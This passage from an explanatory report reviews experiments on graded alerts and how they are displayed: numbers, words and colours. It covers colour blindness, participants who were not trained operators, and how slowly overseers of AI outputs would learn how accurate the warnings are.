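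Graded alerts don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found no benefit from them in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, but the levels in these alerts about nearby aircraft indicated distance rather than the likelihood that an alert was true.

### Numbers, words and colours

None of these experiments shows whether people act better on a number, a word or a colour. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because they thought words were easier to interpret, and because researchers disagree about what numbers mean. One study they cite treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But they didn't test percentages, and people can disagree about what words mean too, as President Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" showed.

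The alarm experiments combined colours with words. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, yellow appeared with "potentially too high", amber with "probably too high" and red with "too high". The students had practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then learned what share of the alerts at each level were true. Their responses closely matched the alerts' accuracy, but this may owe more to the preparation than to the colours. A fair comparison would keep the advice, its accuracy and the training the same and change only the display.

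Manzey and colleagues excluded volunteers with red-green colour blindness from their first experiment, but an employer can't assume that every overseer can tell the colours apart. A coloured grade therefore also needs a word or symbol.

Most of the evidence comes from people without professional training in the task. The alarm studies used students, Colombatto and Fleming used crowd workers, and Fregosi and colleagues accepted any adult. Trained operators might know their systems better and have more reason to take a warning seriously. But they might also have seen far more false alarms than a participant sees in a session of an hour or two.

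Overseers would also learn more slowly than the students did from experience alone. In the plant simulation, 30% of containers were faulty, and a student saw 68 alerts in about 20 minutes. If 1% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and an overseer handles 100 a day, the "stop" grade in the example appears about once a day. The overseer would need months to find out that only 55% of those warnings are true, unless the developer displays that figure next to the grade.
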